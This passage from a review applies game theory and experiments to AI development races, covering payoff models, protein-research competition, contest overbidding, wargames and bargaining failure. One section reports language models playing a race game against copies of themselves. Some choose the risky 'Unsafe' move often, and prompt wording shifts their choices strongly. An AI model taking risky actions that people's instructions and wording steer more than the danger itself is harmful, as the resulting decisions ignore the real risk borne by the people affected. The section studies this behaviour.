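| 3 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With more firms, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize but would still suffer the full harm of a disaster. Five firms would all be better off if nobody built the AI. But a firm that stopped spending on speed while the other four continued would raise its expected loss from 0.14 to 0.29, so it stays in the race.

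Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar turning point in their model. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of the turning point and lowers it on the other. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

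Competition can also make products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on one provider's AI and finds that they invest more in safety when they compete on safety. But competition also lowers their profits, leaving them less to invest, so more competition can raise or lower total investment.

The type of accident helps explain why this result differs from those of the race models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. Customers can avoid a chatbot that often gives dangerous advice, but they can't easily compare the chances that two companies' future systems will escape control. A company would also gain few customers by lowering a risk that its rivals' customers bear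 too.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Economists often treat an irreversible investment as an option, because a firm can wait and decide later. The more uncertain the outcome, the more a firm can gain by waiting for information. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) asks why the United States and China are still speeding up work on a technology that both consider dangerous. Tan's answer builds on the argument, discussed earlier, that a shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options.

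Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V its value to the first side to deploy it, I the cost of deployment and D the damage that a catastrophe would do to each side. If coming second is worth nothing, the two sides can expect:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so going first is better than coming second whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π is 80 percent, I is $1 trillion and D is $20 trillion. Each side prefers to go first if the AI is worth more than $1.25 trillion, but the first side expects a gain only if the AI is worth more than $6.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the AI is worth $4 trillion, the first side expects to lose $1.8 trillion and the second expects to lose $4 trillion.

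Doubling D would raise these losses to $5.8 trillion and $8 trillion, but they would still differ by $2.2 trillion. Tan therefore concludes that a worse catastrophe would not deter either side. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster does make teams more careful, because each team chooses how safe its own AI will be. In Tan's comparison, the chance of safety depends only on how long the research has lasted, so at any moment a side cannot reduce the risk by letting its rival go first.

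This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys yet. If that outcome is worth 0, and two sides that deploy together have an even chance of winning, the payoffs at a value of $4 trillion are 0 when both wait (R), −1.8 for deploying while the rival waits (T), −3.4 when both deploy (P) and −4 for waiting while the rival deploys (S). This is a stag hunt, and a side does better to wait if it is more than 25 percent confident that its rival will wait. Doubling D, the damage from a catastrophe, would lower that threshold to about 9 percent, so a worse catastrophe would make restraint easier after all.

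Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, a pause can still work by building trust, but that trust would have to last as long as the pause. If the AI's value rose above $6.25 trillion before it became any safer, the game would turn into a prisoner's dilemma.

The danger grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own AI would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with only 70 percent. Coming second then means an expected loss of $6 trillion, while going first with an AI worth nothing means an expected loss of $5 trillion. Each side would therefore deploy a worthless system just to stop the other from deploying first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and finds similar reasoning in the public statements of several AI company leaders. The worse the possible catastrophe,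 the stronger this motive, so a small disaster that frightened both sides could speed up the race.

### Evidence from protein research

Nobody has measured whether competition makes a catastrophe from AI more likely. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how competition affects the quality of research in structural biology, where they had also studied the rewards for coming first. A structural biologist can publish a rough model of a protein quickly, or spend longer refining it and risk another team publishing first.

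The Protein Data Bank scores each structure in ways scientists cannot easily manipulate. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index. The scores measure how fine the detail is, how well the model fits data the scientists held back, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. The study covered 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

Hill and Stein compared important structures (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unimportant ones (at the 10th percentile). They predicted each structure's citations using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. Simply comparing contested projects with uncontested ones would be unreliable, because scientists respond to the threat of a rival and may not know whether one exists.

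About 10 percent of important structures were the subject of a race, compared with 6 percent of less important ones. Scientists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. Hill and Stein tested this in several ways:

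| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant structures | 2.5 months | 0.7 |
| The same, within one scientist's work | Not statistically significant | 0.5 |
| The same, relative to groups under less pressure to publish | 4 months | 0.4 |
| Human proteins and those of other organisms | 2 months | 0.2 |

Adjusting for protein size reduced the first estimate of lost quality by only about a tenth. The third comparison, with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, is the most persuasive. These groups aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If important proteins were just harder to map, the quality of these groups' work on them should have fallen by as much. It fell by much less, and the groups spent slightly longer on important structures instead of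 rushing them. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because these groups may also feel some competition.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly doing similar work, and told the others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, but they planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks. Two kinds of check, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, fell by more, between 5 and 10 percent. Among 8,237 researchers across several sciences, expecting a rival also shortened projects in every field and reduced planned checks in most. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted replied, and people may not act as they say they would.

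These results support the race models' basic assumption that people who fear losing will give up some quality for speed. They don't show how much safety an AI company would give up. Fear of a disaster might make a company more careful than a biologist, who doesn't risk one by publishing a poor structure. But the biologists gave up quality even though the loser in their field still receives about four-fifths as many citations as the winner.

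Drug designers generally need detail of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of this. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to grow new crystals and repeat the experiment, which typically cost $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and that it would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time.

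## How people and AI models behave in race experiments

Structural biologists told Hill and Stein that a rival would make them finish sooner, but that rival was hypothetical. In experiments where people compete against real opponents for small sums of money, they usually spend more on winning than theory predicts. In a race modelled on AI development, people's choices were more closely related to their rival's behaviour than to the level of danger. Language models playing the same race have behaved very differently from one another.

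### Paying too much to win

In the contest model described earlier, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the model predicts that two players competing for $8 will spend $2 each. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments with contests of this kind, the first of which tested this $8 case. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than predicted. The median excess was 72 percent, and in several experiments the average player lost money.

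The excess tends to grow with the number of rivals. One of the experiments varied the size of the contest, and its results imply these totals:

| Players | Predicted total spending, as a share of the prize | Excess over the prediction | Actual total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

Nine players together spent almost three times what the prize was worth.

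Some of this is probably error. In one test, four players competed for a prize of 120, and theory predicted that each would spend 22.5 whether their budget was 40 or 60. Those with 60 spent 29.3 on average and those with 40 spent 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 that random choices would produce. (As Sheremeta points out, people with bigger budgets may also simply be willing to spend more.)

Many players also seem to enjoy winning. When the same experimenter offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40 percent of players still paid to compete for it, and they tended to have spent the most on the real prize. A few may have bid only because they thought the experimenter expected it. In another experiment, the choices of 67 percent of players suggested that they cared about earning more than their rivals. Grieco attributed the same concern for relative gains to states.

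Players' spending came closer to the predicted amount when experimenters divided the prize in proportion to spending than when the winner took all of it, although the prediction was the same under both rules. A divided prize has no single winner, and players can see more easily what each extra dollar earns them.

Most people in contest experiments are students spending money the experimenter has just given them. Players who had to earn their money spent less, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a company would waste. Experienced managers should also make fewer errors, but they may enjoy winning as much as students do. People also overspend in all-pay auctions, but in experiments modelled on competition for a promotion, average effort is close to what theory predicts. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that despite the overspending, most of the theory's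 predictions about what makes people spend more or less are correct, including the prediction that a clear disadvantage discourages effort.

People can also agree to limit or avoid these contests. When two contestants were allowed to talk, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, one player could pay the other not to compete, or both could agree to award the prize by coin toss. Players often accepted the coin toss even when one of them was stronger, or when the loser didn't have to accept the result.

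### A race with a choice between Safe and Unsafe

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, includes danger, which contest experiments leave out. The researchers paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds.

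The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent if the winner had chosen it in every round. Losers always kept their earnings.

As described in the first section, choosing Unsafe earns more points in any single round. Over the whole race, though, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68(1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. The safe pair therefore does better when p exceeds about 13 percent.

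If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the first can expect 121.6(1 − p) and the second 5.4. In the three treatments, the expected points were:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

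Over the whole race, the 10 percent treatment is a deadlock, and the 60 and 90 percent treatments are stag hunts. A maximum between about 13 and 51 percent would have made the race a prisoner's dilemma. A player choosing between these two plans should be safe only if they are at least 68 percent confident that the rival will be safe in the 60 percent treatment, or at least 3 percent confident in the 90 percent treatment.

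Real players can change their minds during the race, which makes safety harder to sustain. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Their average age was 28, and about half were women. Each received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

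Players chose Unsafe often in every treatment. After the first round, they did so 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but there was no detectable difference.

The drop between 10 percent and the higher levels was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and risk may not have caused it. The researchers ran the treatments one after another and added the 10 percent version only after seeing that their prediction had failed. About 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. The drop was no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

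Attitudes to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 65 percent. Some of this may come from differences between pairs, because two players who both like Unsafe will appear to be copying each other. In a second analysis that allowed for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

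The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). After players had chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. It is still plausible that falling behind leads players to take more risks, because people in earlier tournament experiments often took more risks when they were unlikely to win. But a new experiment is needed to test this.

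Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so the results cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The stakes were also tiny. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, two players could expect to earn £1.18 each from the race if both always played Safe, and 14 pence each if both always played Unsafe. A company risking its survival would have much more reason to work out the odds than a player who might lose a pound.

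Private risk is a more serious limitation, because a setback in this game never harms the rival. At 90 percent risk, a player can even score higher by losing. If one player chooses Safe in the first of the nine rounds and both otherwise always choose Unsafe, the winner can expect about 12 points and the loser about 17. Losing would not have this advantage if the winner's setback also harmed the loser. Shared risk could make players more careful, since they could no longer escape it by losing, or less careful, since a rival's choices might ruin them anyway. The experiment doesn't show which, so its results are more informative about companies that risk their own products and money than about states that might cause a catastrophe.

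### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the 340 people with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing this game against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

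They also reacted differently to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people (without the first round) and for five of the models:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

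The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5, one of the two Anthropic models, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was higher. This plan earns a pair more than any other in the earlier table. It would have earned less against a rival that took advantage of it, but Claude Opus 5 played only against a copy of itself.

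GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but individuals can differ widely from an average. Pham and colleagues grouped the players by their moves in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe.

The rival's last move was the best single predictor of what people did next, as in the original experiment, and of what Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It hardly mattered for GPT-5-nano. Even for people, predictions based on the rival's last move, the gap, the risk and other facts about the race were only slightly better than guessing.

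Instructions about risk affected the models far more than personal attitudes to risk affected people. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. In the seven models tested, two of which were not in the main comparison, changing the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People who had picked the riskiest gamble differed from those who had picked the safest by only about five points. If a company let a model make decisions like these, an employee's wording of the instructions could influence the decisions more than the danger does.

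It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a full comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model than the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. The seven models would probably do better, but they could make sensible choices without calculating correctly. Most of them are small, inexpensive models, and their developers have since released more capable ones.

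### More than two players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time.

These races are a poor test of how the number of competitors alone affects behavior, because adding players also made safety less rewarding. In each round, the rules split a fixed reward of 4 points among all the players and deduct 1 point from each player who chooses Safe. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns a third of a point in a three-player race, earns nothing in a four-player race, and loses a fifth of a point in a five-player race.

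The races show why it is hard to study the effect of falling behind. When its prompt did not describe an executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who often choose Unsafe move faster and so become leaders. The data on people have the same problem, since nobody assigned them their places in the race.

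*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) provides better evidence about group size, using a group version of the stag hunt. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

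In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number fell to 1 within a few rounds, and most players eventually lowered theirs to match. Pairs who stayed together usually reached 7. Later experiments also found that larger groups tend to settle on lower numbers.

Group size matters so much because a player who chooses 7 has to rely on every other member. If each of the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that they will all choose 7. A player in a pair must therefore be at least 50 percent confident of one other person, while a player in a group of 15 must be about 95 percent confident of each of the others, assuming they choose independently. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also traces the results to players' uncertainty about what others would do.

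AI development resembles this game if a single reckless developer could cause a disaster for everyone, because careful developers would then be no safer than the least careful one. Unlike these players, however, governments and companies can talk to one another. They can also watch for early signs that someone is about to stop cooperating.

### Playing governments and companies

Role-playing games allow many more choices than a laboratory race, including threats, treaties and espionage. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 participants, divided into teams that usually represented the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies from each country. The teams chose policies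 and research projects, sometimes secretly, and a facilitator decided what happened, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game was AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

Technology companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. In quite a few sessions, the losing side launched an attack to stop the leader. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few sessions, and usually at least one of them then broke the agreement. In almost all sessions, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew a lot about the dangers and had argued for safety earlier in the game.

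The players were more relevant to AI policy than a typical laboratory sample, because at least 39 sessions included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Their behaviour suggests that knowing about a danger does not by itself stop people from racing.

But the design of the game pushed them in that direction. Each team had its own conditions for victory, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. It also ended at about the time the most advanced AI appeared, so a team that waited could run out of turns, and one that broke an agreement had little time to face the consequences. After a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have given some players the idea of defecting. Unlike a real president or chief executive, the players lost nothing real if the dice destroyed the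 imaginary world.

The players were also guessing how other people would act. Most came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to give safety a high priority, but this shows what Western players expect of China, not what its government would do.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own influence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They had completed reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions, so phrases such as "quite a few" rest partly on memory. Their account is much more useful for identifying ways a race could go wrong than for estimating how likely each one is.

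Teams that had done careful safety work still ended up at war, because the side that was behind feared that the winner would impose its values on everyone else. After seeing this, the facilitators came to think that if a single AI system is going to dominate, both sides need a promise that they will keep their independence, and that it would take very strong technical and institutional safeguards to make the winner keep that promise.

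## Why rivals fail to reach deals that would benefit both

Teams in Intelligence Rising rarely agreed to slow down, and rarely kept the agreements they made. Yet racing wastes money and creates danger, so both sides should be able to find a deal that suits them better. The political scientist James Fearon posed the same puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are dividing something worth 100. Either can start a fight, in which each loses 10 and the winner gets everything. If their chances are even, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40, such as 55 and 45. A's share can therefore be anywhere between 40 and 60, a range of 20, which equals the total the two save by not fighting.

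A race is also a costly gamble. For example, the two firms that each spent $2.5 million competing for a $10 million market could have drawn lots for it and kept their money.

Leaders may miss deals that would benefit both sides because they are irrational, or because other people bear the costs of fighting. Fearon set these explanations aside and asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching a deal. He considered private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, prizes that can't be divided, and promises that neither side can trust the other to keep.

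### Secrets and bluffs

If two rivals are both too optimistic about winning, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from fighting and will reject any deal that offers less, but they cannot both get 60 out of 100. AI companies could easily make this mistake, since each knows about its own unreleased models but not its rivals'.

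Each side gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so each has reason to exaggerate and to disbelieve the other. This makes it hard for them to compare what they know and agree on who would probably win. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from Russia if Austria moved against Serbia, and when Russia warned that it would not tolerate this, German leaders took little notice. Fearon found that, in a simple bargaining model, announcements that require no sacrifice do not change the risk of war.

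Even a side that wants to reveal its true strength may weaken itself too much by doing so. Before they went to war in 1904, Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. Japan might have won concessions by sharing what it knew, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI company has a similar problem if the evidence that proves its lead would also help its rivals catch up.

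An action is more convincing than words if a bluffer would not dare to take it. A government can mobilize troops to show that it is willing to fight, but this works because it makes war more likely. A company that builds an enormous data centre to prove its determination likewise speeds up the race.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that secrets cannot fully explain war. In the usual models that blame secrecy, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. But Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Openness could have the same effect in a technology race if it revealed that one side would soon be able to dominate the other.

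### Prizes that nobody can divide

Rivals may fail to reach a deal when they cannot divide the prize. Only one competitor can be first, just as only one prince can sit on a throne. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell argues that an indivisible prize never rules out a deal. A fight between A and B over a prize worth 100 is already a lottery with even odds, and it destroys 20 of that value. A coin toss offers the same odds and destroys nothing, so each side can expect 50 instead of 40. The hard part is making the loser accept the result, since it can expect 40 from fighting and gets nothing by giving way. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the losing party cannot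 then go to court.

If two governments tossed a coin to decide which of them would develop superintelligence, the loser would have a strong reason to start a secret project. The deal would therefore depend on whether the winner could trust the loser not to start one.

### Promises that nobody can trust

Now suppose that A will soon have a technology that raises its chance of winning a fight from 50 to 90 percent:

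| | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Most that B can get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A has the technology | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After A has it | 80 | 0 | 20 |

If B waits, A will accept no less than 80, which leaves B with 20 at most. B can expect 40 by fighting now, so it fights. A would much prefer to promise B a permanent 45 and keep 55, but it faces a commitment problem. Once A has the technology, it can expect 80 by breaking the promise. B can see this in advance, so it does not believe A.

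Rivals can fail to reach a deal even when neither is greedy or misunderstands the other. Fearon points out that a state whose rival is growing stronger may go to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked. Germany's leaders feared such terms in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austrian interests in the Balkans, but nobody would have expected it to keep that promise.

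B may also be able to race. If it can develop the same technology at the same time for a cost of 5, the odds will stay even and an equal division will leave B with 45, which is better than fighting. But if A also spends 5, both end up with 45, when they could have had 50 each if neither had developed the technology.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is worth 40 and the saving is 20. If A's chance of winning rose only to 65 percent, B could get up to 45 by waiting and would not need to fight. As in Powell's model of relative gains, the problem is worse when fighting does less damage. If a cyberattack could settle the dispute at the same odds with damage of only 2 to each side, B would attack to prevent any shift of more than four percentage points.

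A deal is also harder to reach when power shifts suddenly. Suppose the 100 arrives as 10 a year for ten years, and the winner of a fight takes whatever remains. If A's chance of winning jumps to 90 percent after the first year, A can expect 71 from fighting over the remaining 90. Even if B takes all of the first year's 10, it can get only 29 in total, so it fights at the start. If A's chance rises by four points a year instead, A can expect only about 39 from a fight after the first year. B can collect much of the prize before A becomes strong, and a peaceful deal could give B as much as 60. If AI research speeds itself up, power is more likely to shift suddenly, which leaves little time for such a deal.

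Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to extract further concessions, and the Soviet Union invaded. A deal that gave a rival advanced chips could meet the same objection, because the chips might strengthen the rival's position in the next negotiation.

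Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify a race or an attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a far more capable state could not be confident of destroying or stopping all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The rival could add decoys, hide more weapons or smuggle bombs across the border. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. In the example, if a fight did 60 in damage to each side instead of 10, B would expect a net loss of 10 from fighting now, and no shift in the odds could make fighting worthwhile.

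Governments' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon. Rendall and colleagues accept that such fears have led to preventive wars before. But they doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI, partly because leaders with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Their dismissal would make war less likely, but would also make them slower to recognize the danger of losing control of AI.

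### When rivals meet again and again

Governments that cannot enforce a contract can still punish each other later. Suppose two rivals play a prisoner's dilemma many times and follow a strategy called a grim trigger, in which both hold back until one of them races, and then both race forever. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. This weight is lower if the player is impatient or if the game might end before the next round.

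Holding back in every round is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player that races now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w) in total. Restraint is at least as good if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gets T = 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, R = 3 if both cooperate, and P = 1 if both defect. Cooperation can last only if w, the weight players give the next round relative to the current one, is at least 0.5. If T is 50 and the other payoffs stay the same, w must be at least 0.96, so even a perfectly patient player would need to be 96 percent sure of another round.

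The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this idea famous with two computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Both times the winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won the tournaments by getting other programs to cooperate for long runs.

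Tit for tat goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does, so in Axelrod's game it deters cheating only if w, the weight players give the next round relative to the current one, is at least two-thirds. If T, the payoff for racing while the other player holds back, were 50, tit for tat would not deter cheating at any value of w. A player that alternated between racing and holding back would average about 25 per round, far more than the 3 it could get from steady cooperation.

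Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. Cooperation can also break down if both players know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so neither can reward restraint in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Rivals in a technology race face a harder problem if one side's victory ends the competition. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future meetings protects neither of them, because a dead man cannot retaliate.

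The threat of punishment can also fail when victory is possible but not certain. With Axelrod's payoffs and w at 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30, while racing once and then facing punishment is worth 14. But if racing once also had a one-in-five chance of ending the game with a prize of 100, it would be worth about 32, and the threat of punishment would no longer be enough to deter it.

### Two models of the race to human-level AI

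In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two equal countries develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Each chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

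Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first by ½ − x. It is therefore the dominant strategy if

(½ − x) × winner's advantage > c.

As an illustration, suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. These are the payoffs for two different shared costs:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
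|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate alone (T) | 74 | 54 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline against an accelerating rival (S) | 26 | 6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is 10 and a stag hunt when it is 30. In the stag hunt, a country should choose the baseline pace only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will too.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. If the shared cost is 10 and the two countries have agreed to a grim trigger, under which both race permanently once either breaks the agreement, keeping the agreement is worth 60. A country that breaks it gets 74 if AGI arrives in that round, but otherwise faces a mutual race worth 50. Breaking the agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above about 42 percent. Below that,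 the game will probably last long enough for the punishment to take effect.

The effect of a long wait for AGI on cooperation also depends on what the countries earn in the meantime. RAND's model includes these interim returns, such as income from weaker AI. If they are higher when both countries hold back, a long wait makes cooperation easier. If racing earns more, a long wait can destroy cooperation. Suppose that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and that in every round without it each country earns 1 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. Keeping an agreement to hold back is then worth 69, and breaking it is worth about 71. AI companies that earn more by releasing stronger models sooner may put their governments in this position.

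Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in their model, including that both countries judge the risks and rewards in the same way and that acceleration changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. If acceleration also brought AGI sooner, a country that cheated would be more likely to win before its rival could respond.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in a single round each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds AI-based "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread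 to other groups, because both countries then have an interest in limiting them.

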